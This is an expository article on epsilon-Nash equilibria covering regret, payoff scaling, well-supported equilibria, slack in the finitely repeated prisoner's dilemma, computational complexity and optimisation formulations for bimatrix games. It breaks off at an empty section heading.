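# Epsilon-Nash equilibria: what the additive slack guarantees and how rounding errors add up

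## What an epsilon-Nash equilibrium is and what it promises

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon (ε), by changing strategy alone. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950 for games whose players neither communicate nor form coalitions. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium. The approximate version lets each of Nash's conditions fail by up to ε, an allowance known as slack. The slack can represent inertia, with people accepting a small loss rather than changing their habits. In computing, slack is useful because programs round numbers and stop after finitely many steps, so their output seldom meets the equilibrium conditions exactly.

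### One game solved exactly

A finite game has n players, each with a list of actions. For simplicity, we assume every player has the same number of actions, m. A payoff table records what each player receives for each combination of actions. With two players, the table is a pair of matrices, one for each player's payoffs, which is why such a game is called a bimatrix game.

In an invented example, a passenger either buys a ticket or dodges the fare, and an inspector either checks the carriage or skips it. The first number in each cell is the passenger's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

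| | Check | Skip |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy** | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 1 |
| **Dodge** | 0, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

No pair of single actions is stable. If the passenger buys, the inspector does better to skip. If the inspector skips, the passenger does better to dodge. If the passenger dodges, the inspector does better to check, and if the inspector checks, the passenger does better to buy. A stable outcome therefore requires the players to randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a strategy profile is one mixed strategy for each player, with the players drawing their actions independently. A player's expected payoff is the average of that player's entries in the table, each weighted by the probability of its cell. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the others' strategies, and in a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a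 best response.

Let p be the probability that the passenger buys and q the probability that the inspector checks. Buying earns the passenger 0.6 and dodging earns 1 − q. The passenger will mix the two only if they earn the same, so q must be 0.4. Checking earns the inspector 0.8 and skipping earns p, so p must be 0.8. The profile in which the passenger buys 80% of the time and the inspector checks 40% of the time is the game's only Nash equilibrium, with expected payoffs of 0.6 and 0.8. (Each player's probabilities come from the other player's payoffs, which surprises most people at first.)

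### Regret, and how to check it

Now suppose both players are slightly off equilibrium. The passenger buys with probability 0.7 and the inspector checks with probability 0.5. Buying still earns the passenger 0.6, while dodging earns 0.5, so the mixture earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. The passenger would gain 0.03 by always buying. Checking earns the inspector 0.8 and skipping earns 0.7, so the inspector's mixture earns 0.75, and the inspector would gain 0.05 by always checking.

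These possible gains are the players' regrets. A player's regret at a profile is the most that the player could gain by switching strategy while the others stay put, and a profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if every player's regret is at most ε. The slightly wrong profile is therefore a 0.05-Nash equilibrium; the larger of the two regrets decides. In symbols, with u_i for player i's expected payoff, x for the profile and x_−i for the strategies of everyone except i, the condition is

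u_i(x) ≥ u_i(y, x_−i) − ε, for every player i and every strategy y open to i.

This definition contains infinitely many inequalities, because a player can mix actions in infinitely many ways, but it is enough to check the n × m inequalities for single actions. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So if no single action improves on the player's present payoff by more than ε, no mixture does either. In the example, a passenger who switches to buying with probability b earns 0.6b + 0.5(1 − b), which is greatest at b = 1. Some definitions therefore mention only single actions. Babichenko and Peretz (2018), in *Approximate Nash Equilibria via Sampling*, define the concept that way for n players and note that a computer can check any profile in time polynomial in the size of the payoff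 table. Anyone who receives a profile can thus measure its ε without knowing how it was found.

By the same averaging, a player's regret equals the sum, over the player's actions, of each action's probability times its shortfall from the best action. The passenger puts probability 0.3 on an action that falls 0.1 short, so the passenger's regret is 0.03. The inspector puts probability 0.5 on an action that also falls 0.1 short, so the inspector's regret is 0.05. A regret can be small because the inferior actions are nearly as good as the best one, or because the player rarely uses them. The formula does not distinguish these two cases, though the difference sometimes matters.

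### The payoff scale

Multiplying every payoff in the ticket game by 100, as if changing from euros to cents, leaves the players' incentives and the exact equilibrium the same. But the regrets at the slightly wrong profile become 3 and 5, so a 0.05-Nash equilibrium becomes a 5-Nash equilibrium. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, state the general rule that multiplying the payoffs by a positive number c turns an ε-approximate equilibrium into a cε-approximate one. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the regrets, because it shifts the present payoff and the best alternative equally.

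An ε has no meaning without a payoff scale. Authors usually shift and rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that ε measures regret as a fraction of the range from the worst possible payoff to the best. On this scale every strategy profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium, so only values well below 1 are informative. Some authors use a scale from −1 to 1 instead, which doubles the ε of the same profile. *A One-Saddle 1/5 Approximation Algorithm for Common-Kernel Bimatrix Games* (2026) notes that the constants it cites from earlier work hold only on their declared payoff scale.

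When a game has a few extreme payoffs, a small ε after normalisation can hide a gain that is large relative to the ordinary payoffs. Suppose the railway introduces a large fine, so that a dodger who meets the inspector gets −99 instead of 0. The passenger's payoffs now span 100 units. If the passenger always buys and the inspector always skips, the passenger could still gain 0.4 by dodging, but rescaling to the unit interval reduces this regret to 0.004. The inspector has no regret, so a profile that was only a 0.4-Nash equilibrium of the old game is a 0.004-Nash equilibrium of the new, normalised one. Yet the fine is never paid in this profile, and the temptation to dodge is as strong as before.

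Measuring regret as a percentage removes the problem of scale, but the result then depends on where zero is set. A relative (or multiplicative) epsilon-Nash equilibrium requires each player to earn at least (1 − ε) times the best available payoff, while the additive condition requires at least the best available payoff minus ε. Huang and Teng present both in *On the Approximation and Smoothed Complexity of Leontief Market Equilibria*. Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant preserves the relative condition, but adding a constant may not. A player who earns 0.01 when 0.02 was available forgoes half of the attainable payoff. If 0.5 is added to every payoff, the same player earns 0.51 out of a possible 0.52, a shortfall of less than 2%. With negative payoffs, even an exact equilibrium can fail the relative condition. If the best a player can get is −1, the condition requires at least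 −1 + ε, which is more than the player can earn. The relative notion therefore needs a meaningful zero and payoffs that do not fall below it.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the relative condition implies the additive one for the same ε, because ε times the best payoff is at most ε. The converse fails, as in the example of the player who gets 0.01 when the best payoff is 0.02. From here on, ε is additive, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

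### The well-supported version

Goldberg and Turchetta (2014), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, observe that the additive condition lets players put a little probability on arbitrarily bad actions. A stricter notion, the well-supported epsilon-Nash equilibrium, rules this out. It requires every action in a player's support, the set of actions the player uses with positive probability, to earn within ε of the best response.

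Every well-supported epsilon-Nash equilibrium is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, since an average of payoffs that are each within ε of the best is itself within ε of the best. The slightly wrong profile of the ticket game shows a mild gap in the other direction. It is a 0.05-Nash equilibrium, but both players use an action that falls 0.1 short, so it is well-supported only from ε = 0.1 upwards. The gap can be as wide as the scale allows, as a game from Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, demonstrates:

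| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player always chooses Bottom, and the column player chooses Left with probability 0.01 and Right otherwise. The row player gets 1, the maximum payoff. The column player gets 1 from Right and 0 from Left, so 0.99 on average, and has a regret of 0.01. This is a 0.01-Nash equilibrium. However, Left is in the column player's support and pays 1 less than Right, which is the full range of payoffs. The profile is therefore well-supported only for ε = 1, a condition that every profile satisfies. Replacing 0.01 with any smaller positive probability lowers the regret but not the well-supported ε.

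The obvious remedy in this game is to stop playing Left. Chen and colleagues proved that deleting bad actions works for every two-player game, but to obtain a well-supported ε-equilibrium they start from a profile whose ordinary slack is only ε²/8. An action is bad here if it falls short of the player's best by at least ε/2. A player's bad actions have total probability at most ε/4, because otherwise moving it all to the best action would gain more than (ε/2) × (ε/4) = ε²/8, which the starting profile rules out. Chen and colleagues delete the bad actions for both players and spread their probability over the actions that remain. Since each player has moved at most ε/4 of probability and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected payoff of any action of the opponent changes by at most ε/4, and the difference between two such payoffs by at most ε/2. Each remaining action was less than ε/2 behind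 the best before the change, so it is less than ε behind afterwards.

To produce a well-supported 0.1-equilibrium, this conversion has to start from a slack of 0.00125, which is eighty times smaller. If ε shrinks as the game grows, the two kinds of equilibrium are about equally hard to compute, since squaring ε and dividing by 8 is a modest tightening by the standards of complexity theory. But the conversion is useless for a profile with a slack of, say, 0.3, since it yields a well-supported slack above 1. The stricter notion also has a relative form, which *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) defines by requiring every action in the support to earn at least (1 − ε) times the best payoff.

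### Why settle for an approximation

The ticket game had a simple exact solution. One reason to accept an approximate solution in other games is that some equilibria have irrational probabilities, which can't be written exactly as fractions. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has at least one equilibrium with rational probabilities. Once we know which actions each player uses in an equilibrium, the remaining conditions are linear in the probabilities. Chen and colleagues explain that a linear system of this kind with rational coefficients has a rational solution if it has any solution.

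With three players the conditions contain products. What an action earns for one player depends on the probability of a pair of actions by the other two, which is one probability times another. Orzech and Rinard (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities*, give a very small example, with three players, two actions each, and no payoffs other than 0, 1 and 2. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the probabilities with which the players choose their first action. They rule out, case by case, every equilibrium in which some player does not randomise. The only candidates left are profiles at which each player is indifferent between the two actions, which means

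- −x₂x₃ + 2x₂ − 1 = 0 for player 1,
- x₁x₃ − x₁ − 2x₃ + 1 = 0 for player 2,
- 3x₁x₂ − 1 = 0 for player 3.

The last equation gives x₁ = 1/(3x₂). Substituting this into the second gives x₂ = (x₃ − 1)/(6x₃ − 3), and the first then becomes x₃² + 3x₃ − 1 = 0. Its only positive root is x₃ = (−3 + √13)/2, about 0.303. The other two probabilities, x₁ ≈ 0.566 and x₂ ≈ 0.589, also involve √13. The game has only this equilibrium, and all of its probabilities are irrational.

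Nash knew of such a game, a simplified three-player poker, and later authors found others. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) contains a three-player example in which the payoffs sum to zero in every outcome and the only equilibrium involves √6.

A computer can store an irrational probability such as (√13 − 3)/2 exactly, as "the positive root of x² + 3x − 1". Orzech and Rinard prove that every game with three players, two actions each and integer payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written using only square roots. But their four-player game has a unique equilibrium whose probabilities are roots of sixth-degree polynomials and cannot be written using square roots, cube roots or any higher roots. For their five-player game, the polynomials have degree 26 and ten-digit coefficients. To follow such an equilibrium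 exactly, a player would also have to draw actions with those probabilities, which takes arithmetic of unlimited precision.

Approximating an equilibrium is easier than finding an exact one. Rounding the three-player solution to 0.57, 0.59 and 0.30 gives the players regrets of roughly 0.0013, 0.0004 and 0.0062. Payoffs run from 0 to 2, so we halve the regrets to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest is then just above 0.003, so the rounded profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with that ε.

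The other reason is that finding an equilibrium is hard, even in two-player games. Nash's existence proof is nonconstructive, as Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) point out in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. Chen and colleagues showed that the two-player problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems for which researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Li and Li (2026) write in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* that this result has driven the extensive search for fast approximate methods. The choice of approximation also matters, because Daskalakis proved in *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* that the relative version stays PPAD-complete even when ε is a constant.

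### What the cap covers

In an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε in expected payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The guarantee covers only expected payoff, so a passenger who dodges the fare and gets caught may well wish they had bought a ticket, whatever their regret was beforehand. It also no longer applies once any player changes strategy. At the slightly wrong profile of the ticket game, a passenger who switches to always buying gains 0.03 but raises the inspector's regret from 0.05 to 0.1.

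The cap also does not apply to players who act together. Suppose two people each choose between an old standard and a new one, and get 0.1 each if both choose the old, 1 each if both choose the new, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing the old standard is an exact Nash equilibrium, with ε = 0, because a player who switches alone gets nothing instead of 0.1. If they switched together, each would gain 0.9. The example also shows that a small ε does not guarantee a good outcome, since ε is as small as possible here and the players still get only a tenth of what they could have had.

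A strategy profile can be an ε-Nash equilibrium for a small ε and still be far from every exact equilibrium. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a small ε allows long stretches of cooperation that occur in no exact equilibrium.

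## The finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma: a small slack that changes the outcome

Economists came to notice the effect of slack on long games by studying cartels. In Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and total output determines the price. The firms would earn most by jointly holding output down, but each could then raise its own profit by producing more. Radner (1980), in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, repeated a model of this kind a finite number of times and let the firms settle for profits close to those of their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given duration in some equilibria. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to the competitive one.

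A simple case suggests why the number of firms matters. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. In a two-firm cartel, a firm that breaks the agreement for one round earns an extra eighth of its cartel profit for that round. In a ten-firm cartel, the extra profit is about twice the firm's cartel profit, because its own share is small and the other nine firms bear most of the fall in price. This larger gain must be averaged over more rounds to fit within the same slack.

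### Cooperation with a known end

The prisoner's dilemma contains the same conflict, with only two players and two actions:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player 2 more than cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1 more if the other defects. In the repeated game, the same two people play T rounds. Both know T and see the other's action after each round. A strategy specifies an action for every possible history of play.

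In the last round, both players defect because their choices can't affect future play. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This argument assumes that the players would respond sensibly after every history, but a Nash equilibrium may contain a foolish plan for a situation that never arises. A similar argument covers every Nash equilibrium. Suppose that some cooperation occurs in one, and take the last round in which a player cooperates with positive probability. By defecting in that round and all later ones, that player would gain at least 1 immediately and lose nothing afterwards, because the equilibrium gave the player 1 in each later round and a player who defects never gets less than 1. The profile was therefore not an equilibrium.

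*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* extends the conclusion to correlated equilibria, in which the players can coordinate through random signals. It also shows that the conclusion is fragile, since even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible in an exact equilibrium.

Slack has a similar effect even when both players know T. Suppose each of them cooperates until someone defects, and defects from then on. If neither ever defects, each gets 3T in total. A player who first defects in round t gets 5 instead of 3 in that round, and then at most 1 instead of 3 in each of the T − t rounds that remain. The total gain is 2 − 2(T − t). With 100 rounds, the possibilities include these:

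| First defection | Total payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 300 | 0 |
| Round 100 | 302 | 2 |
| Round 99 | 300 | 0 |
| Round 98 | 298 | −2 |
| Round 1 | 104 | −196 |

A player gains most by defecting in the last round, which adds 2 in total, or 2/T per round. If we measure payoffs as averages over the whole game, full cooperation is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium when T is at least 2/ε. For 100 rounds, an ε of 0.02 is enough. This would be 0.004 on the unit scale, since the payoffs span 5 units, but the figures below keep the original payoffs. Players who fully cooperate average 3 per round, while every exact equilibrium gives them 1.

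The order in which we fix ε and T matters. In a game of 100 rounds, whoever cooperates last gives up at least 1 in total, or 0.01 per round. So for any ε below 0.01, players who do not randomise must defect throughout. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) point out in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* that Radner obtains cooperation for arbitrarily small ε because the number of rounds grows as ε falls. They prove that in any fixed finite game, a small enough ε leaves only the exact equilibria that survive backward reasoning, at least among profiles without randomisation.

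### When to measure the gain

The small ε arguably results from how we measure the gain from defecting. Defecting in the last round gains a player 2 however long the game is, and this looks negligible only because we divide it by T. We also measured it from the start of the game. A player who reaches round 100, the last round, with cooperation intact chooses between 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, and the previous 99 rounds have no bearing on that choice.

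Discounting has the same effect as averaging. In Mailath and colleagues' version, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. A payoff one round later counts only δ times as much, where δ is below 1. Defecting in the last round of a T-round game gains 1, but discounted to the start of the game, that gain is only δ^(T−1). If δ is 0.9, the discounted gain is below 0.01 once the game has at least 45 rounds.

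Mailath and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements. Under Radner's, which they call ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating after any history, with the gain discounted back to the start of the game. Contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium sets the same limit but values the gain at the moment the player deviates. The gain from defecting in the last round is then a full 1, however long the game has lasted. If ε is below 1 and players do not randomise, both must defect in that round, and the same backward argument as without slack shows that constant defection is the only contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium. Players who randomise can cooperate in the last round with probability ε, since this lowers their payoff by only ε.

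One of their examples has a single player, so it involves no strategic interaction. In each round the player can wait, for a payoff of 0, or end the game, for a payoff of −1. Waiting forever is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan to end the game 44 rounds from now lowers today's discounted payoff by less than 0.01, so it passes the ex ante test for ε = 0.01. But when that round arrives, carrying out the plan lowers the player's payoff by 1.

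Radner also considered a compromise, in which players average over the rounds still to come. Suppose the players in our dilemma plan to cooperate up to some round and then defect for the last r rounds. The temptation to defect early is greatest in the final cooperative round, when defecting gains 2 and r + 1 rounds remain, counting the current one. Cooperating then is acceptable if 2/(r + 1) is at most ε. For ε = 0.02, the players must defect for at least the last 99 rounds, which rules out any cooperation in a game of 99 rounds but allows 901 cooperative rounds in a game of 1,000. Much of Radner's conclusion therefore holds even when players don't average over the whole game, though it still depends on averaging.

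Mailath and colleagues also prefer the contemporaneous measure because an analyst may get a game's payoffs slightly wrong and doesn't want to overlook an equilibrium of the real game. They show that if players are choosing best responses after every history in a game with nearly the same payoffs, their strategy profile is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium of the analyst's game, with an ε that depends on the size of the error and on the discounting. Conversely, every such ε-equilibrium without randomisation is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the analyst's by less than ε/2. Cooperation up to the last round is not an equilibrium of any game with nearly the same payoffs, because making a player prefer 3 to 5 would require changing each payoff by about 1.

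Radner's version seems right to me for someone who adopts a policy at the start and would revise it only for a worthwhile gain over the whole game.

It does not describe a player who reconsiders in every round. For that player, the guarantee that deviating gains at most ε stops holding before the game ends.

### Small regret and closeness to an exact equilibrium

A profile can be "approximately" an equilibrium because no player can gain much by deviating from it, or because its probabilities are close to those of an exact equilibrium. These meanings can differ even with one player and two actions. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, the player gets 0 from action L and ε/2 from action R. The only exact equilibrium is to play R. Always playing L has a regret of ε/2, so it is an ε-equilibrium, but it is as far as possible from the exact equilibrium because it gives L probability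 1 instead of 0.

The discrepancy disappears here once the slack is smaller than the difference between the two payoffs. Similarly, in every finite game, for any distance we choose, there is a positive ε so small that every ε-Nash equilibrium lies within that distance of an exact one. But this ε may be far too small to be useful. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) studies how small ε has to be as games get larger, and finds a sharp difference between two-player and three-player games.

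They start from the function that Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. It takes a profile and shifts probability towards actions that would earn a player more than the present mixture does. If a player uses action j with probability x_j and would gain g_j by switching to it, the new probability is

(x_j + max{0, g_j}) / (1 + Σ_l max{0, g_l}),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. The function leaves a profile unchanged exactly when no switch offers a gain, so its fixed points are the Nash equilibria. At the slightly wrong profile of the ticket game, the passenger buys with probability 0.7 and could gain 0.03 by always buying. The function moves this probability to 0.73/1.03, or about 0.709.

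Etessami and Yannakakis call a point a weak approximation if the function barely moves it, and a strong approximation if it is near a true fixed point. For Nash's function, finding a weak approximation is equivalent to finding an ε-Nash equilibrium, apart from a moderate change in ε. A strong approximation with a small enough error is also a weak one, because small changes in the probabilities have small effects on payoffs. But a weak approximation can be far from every fixed point.

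For two players, Etessami and Yannakakis show that an ε whose number of binary digits grows only polynomially with the description of the game and the desired distance is small enough to guarantee that every ε-Nash equilibrium is that close to an exact one. They take an ε-Nash equilibrium and set aside the actions with probability at most √ε. Every other action must earn within √ε of the best, since otherwise moving its probability to the best action would gain more than ε. They then look for a nearby profile that violates the exact equilibrium conditions as little as possible. For two players this is a linear program, and the smallest violation is a fraction with a denominator of limited size. That violation is at most √ε, and they choose ε so that √ε is below the smallest positive fraction the program could produce. The violation must therefore be zero, so the nearby profile is an exact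 equilibrium.

### Why three players make closeness harder

This argument breaks down with three players, because the equilibrium conditions then contain products of probabilities and are no longer linear. Etessami and Yannakakis use these products to encode arithmetic in games. They build small subgames in which, at equilibrium, one probability must equal the product of two others, up to a fixed scaling. A chain of these subgames can square 1/2 repeatedly, giving t = 1/2^(2^r) after r squarings. Ten squarings give a decimal with 308 zeros after the point, and each further squaring roughly doubles the number of zeros, while the description of the game grows only polynomially in r.

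This can be turned into an example about distance, starting with a three-player game that has a single equilibrium. In that equilibrium, player 1 uses two particular actions with probabilities proportional to t and 2t. A fourth player is then added, with one action corresponding to each of these two, who gets 1 for matching player 1's action and 0 otherwise. In the exact equilibrium, the fourth player always picks the second action because it is twice as likely to match.

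Now suppose the fourth player always picks the first action. The fourth player's expected loss is less than t. The other three players' payoffs do not depend on the fourth player, so their payoffs and incentives do not change. The new profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for an ε below 1/2^(2^r), but the fourth player's probabilities are the exact reverse of those in the only equilibrium. Writing this ε in binary would take exponentially more digits than describing the game. With three players, Etessami and Yannakakis get the same result with a distance just short of 1.

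No real player would mind a loss this small, so the example does not weaken the ε-Nash guarantee. It matters to someone who wants to use the approximate profile to learn how players behave in the exact equilibrium, because they cooperate in the first and defect in the second.

The example of the guessing player also shows why computing a point near an equilibrium is hard. Suppose player 1's two probabilities are proportional to a sum of square roots, √a₁ + √a₂ + … , and to a whole number b. At equilibrium the guesser picks the first action with certainty if the sum is larger than b, and the second if it is smaller. Computing the guesser's equilibrium probability to within, say, 0.49 would therefore reveal which number is larger. This comparison is difficult because the two numbers may agree to a great many decimal places. When Etessami and Yannakakis wrote, researchers had been trying since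 the 1970s to establish whether the problem even belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly. Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium avoids the difficulty, because when the numbers nearly agree, either guess has a tiny regret.

Knowing which actions the players use in an equilibrium is enough to solve a two-player game, but it may not help with three players. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that approximating the equilibrium of a three-player game is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, even when the game has only one equilibrium and every player uses every action in it.

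Finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is in the complexity class PPAD for any number of players. For exact equilibria of games with three or more players, Etessami and Yannakakis define FIXP, a class of fixed-point problems for functions built from ordinary arithmetic, maxima and minima. Finding a Nash equilibrium is one of the hardest problems in this class. Restricting the functions to piecewise linear ones gives PPAD. The best general upper limit they give for strong approximation is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. In seminar slides on the same work, *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points* (2007), they conjecture that the doubly exponential example is essentially the worst possible. They also ask whether any algorithm can guarantee closeness to an exact equilibrium and still run reasonably well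 in practice.

Whether getting close to an exact equilibrium is worth this effort depends on the use. For some other fixed-point problems, such as finding the probability that a population dies out, a weak approximation is of interest only if it happens to be near the true answer. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) treats games as different, because small regret matters to the players whether or not an exact equilibrium is nearby.

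That defence is harder to make for stricter kinds of equilibrium. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium must remain reasonable when players occasionally make mistakes. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) reports no natural counterpart of the ε-Nash equilibrium for this concept in games with three or more players, so it studies only how to find a point close to an exact solution. This is as hard, up to polynomial factors in running time, as finding a point close to an exact Nash equilibrium. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) reports the same level of difficulty for a related refinement, used in games where players move in sequence.

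## A two-player game rewritten as an optimisation problem: where the slack comes from

General-purpose optimisation software can search for an equilibrium if we describe the game as a list of unknown numbers, the equations and inequalities they must satisfy and, optionally, a quantity to maximise. The software works with rounded numbers and accepts any answer that violates the conditions by less than a set tolerance. It therefore returns an ε-Nash equilibrium even when the conditions describe only exact equilibria, and the size of ε depends partly on how we write the conditions.

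### The conditions as inequalities

Let A be the payoff table of the player who chooses the row, and B that of the player who chooses the column. Write x and y for the lists of their probabilities. Against y, row i earns an expected payoff of (Ay)_i. The row player's own expected payoff is the average of these numbers weighted by x, written x'Ay. In the same way, column j earns the column player (B'x)_j, and the column player's own expected payoff is x'By. The pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

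- x'Ay ≥ (Ay)_i for every row i,
- x'By ≥ (B'x)_j for every column j,

where the entries of x and of y are not negative and sum to 1. Ahmadi and Zhang (2017), in *Semidefinite Programming and Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, write the approximate version by subtracting ε from each right-hand side:

- x'Ay ≥ (Ay)_i − ε for every row i,
- x'By ≥ (B'x)_j − ε for every column j.

These inequalities are again the definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Their right-hand sides are linear in the probabilities, but their left-hand sides contain products such as x₁y₂. Without those products, we could use linear programming, a standard method that solves even very large problems quickly.

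### The Mangasarian–Stone program

Mangasarian and Stone (1964), in *Two-person nonzero-sum games and quadratic programming*, turned the search for an equilibrium into the maximisation of a single quantity. Their program moves the products out of the constraints with the help of two extra unknowns, α and β, which are upper limits on what any row or column can earn:

maximise x'Ay + x'By − α − β

subject to (Ay)_i ≤ α for every row i and (B'x)_j ≤ β for every column j, with x and y probability distributions.

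The maximum is always 0, and only equilibria reach it. Fischer and Gupte (2022) give a short proof in *Multilinear formulations for computing a Nash equilibrium of multi-player games*. Since x'Ay is an average of numbers that are at most α, it is at most α, and x'By is at most β for the same reason. So the objective is never positive. At a Nash equilibrium, we can set α and β equal to the players' expected payoffs. The constraints then hold, because no action pays more, and the objective is 0. Every game has an equilibrium, so the maximum is exactly 0. Conversely, if a point has value 0, x'Ay equals α and x'By equals β. No row then pays more than x'Ay and no column pays more than x'By, so (x, y) is an equilibrium.

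A point that satisfies the constraints but falls below the maximum still gives an approximate equilibrium. Suppose its value is −η. The row player's regret is the largest (Ay)_i minus x'Ay, which is at most α − x'Ay. The column player's regret is at most β − x'By. These two bounds add up to η, so the regrets sum to at most η. Neither regret can be negative, so each is at most η and the pair is an η-Nash equilibrium. We can therefore stop the program at any such point and read a guarantee off the objective. Kannan and Theobald, in *Games of fixed rank*, use this sum of the two players' losses to measure how far a pair is from equilibrium.

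In the ticket game, the calculation looks like this:

| | Slightly wrong profile | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of buying, of checking | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| Passenger's payoff from buying, from dodging | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Inspector's payoff from checking, from skipping | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Smallest possible α and β | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Expected payoffs x'Ay and x'By | 0.57, 0.75 | 0.6, 0.8 |
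| Objective | −0.08 | 0 |

The objective value of −0.08 is the negative of the sum of the regrets, 0.03 and 0.05. From the objective alone, we would know only that the profile is a 0.08-Nash equilibrium, though it is also a 0.05-Nash equilibrium.

The ticket game is easier to solve than most because the products in its objective cancel. The two players' total payoff is 0.6 higher when the passenger buys than when they dodge, whatever the inspector does, and 0.2 higher when the inspector skips than when they check, whatever the passenger does. The objective is therefore 1 + 0.6p − 0.2q − α − β, where p is the probability of buying and q that of checking, and the problem is a linear program. Kannan and Theobald show that any game with this additive pattern has the same equilibria as some zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Two Algorithms for Computing Exact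 and Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2019) gives a test, running in time proportional to the size of the payoff tables, for whether a game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

In the game of the old and new standards, the products don't cancel. The objective is 0 when both players choose the old standard and 0 when both choose the new one. Halfway between, where every probability is 1/2, each player's expected payoff is 0.275 while α and β are 0.5, so the objective is −0.45. Because the objective dips between two peaks, it is not concave, and no known method quickly finds the highest point of every non-concave function.

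Kannan and Theobald study games between these extremes, where A + B has a fixed rank k. This means that A + B is a sum of k tables, each formed by multiplying a number for the row by a number for the column. Their algorithm finds strategies whose regrets sum to less than ε times the largest entry of A + B, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the input.

### Either unused or a best response

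Like regret, the gap between α and the row player's payoff can be split up by action:

α − x'Ay = Σ_i x_i (α − (Ay)_i).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. At an equilibrium, each action is therefore either unused or a best response. A condition that at least one of two non-negative numbers must be zero is called a complementarity condition.

*Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) minimises the largest of these products instead of their sum. If the largest is ω, a player with m actions has a regret of at most mω, because the regret is at most the sum of m such terms. With 100 actions, an ω of one millionth guarantees a regret of at most 0.0001. But a product can be small when only one of its factors is small, so this guarantee covers ordinary ε-Nash equilibria and not well-supported ones.

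A mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, separates the two cases. Ganzfried (2020), in *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium*, builds on a version for two players by Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer. Each action i gets a switch b_i that is either 0 or 1. Let r_i be the action's shortfall from the best response and U the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. The program requires

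- x_i ≤ 1 − b_i,
- r_i ≤ U b_i.

If the switch is 1, the player can't use the action, and the other inequality places no real limit on the shortfall. If the switch is 0, the player may use the action, but its shortfall must be zero. The solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

If we relax the rule for shortfalls to r_i ≤ ε + U b_i, any action with positive probability must still have its switch at 0, so it falls short by at most ε. This is the definition of a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium. If we instead relax the rule for probabilities to x_i ≤ δ + 1 − b_i, a player could put probability δ on each of several very bad actions, and the regret could reach (m − 1)δ on the unit payoff scale.

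Fischer and Gupte include two programs whose penalties reflect the same distinction. One minimises the total shortfall of the actions the players are allowed to use. If we stop it early with a penalty of F, no action in use falls short by more than F, so the result is well-supported for ε = F. The other minimises the total probability on inferior actions. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, stopping it at a penalty of G limits each player's regret to G, but the inferior actions may fall short by as much as 1.

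### How a tolerance becomes slack

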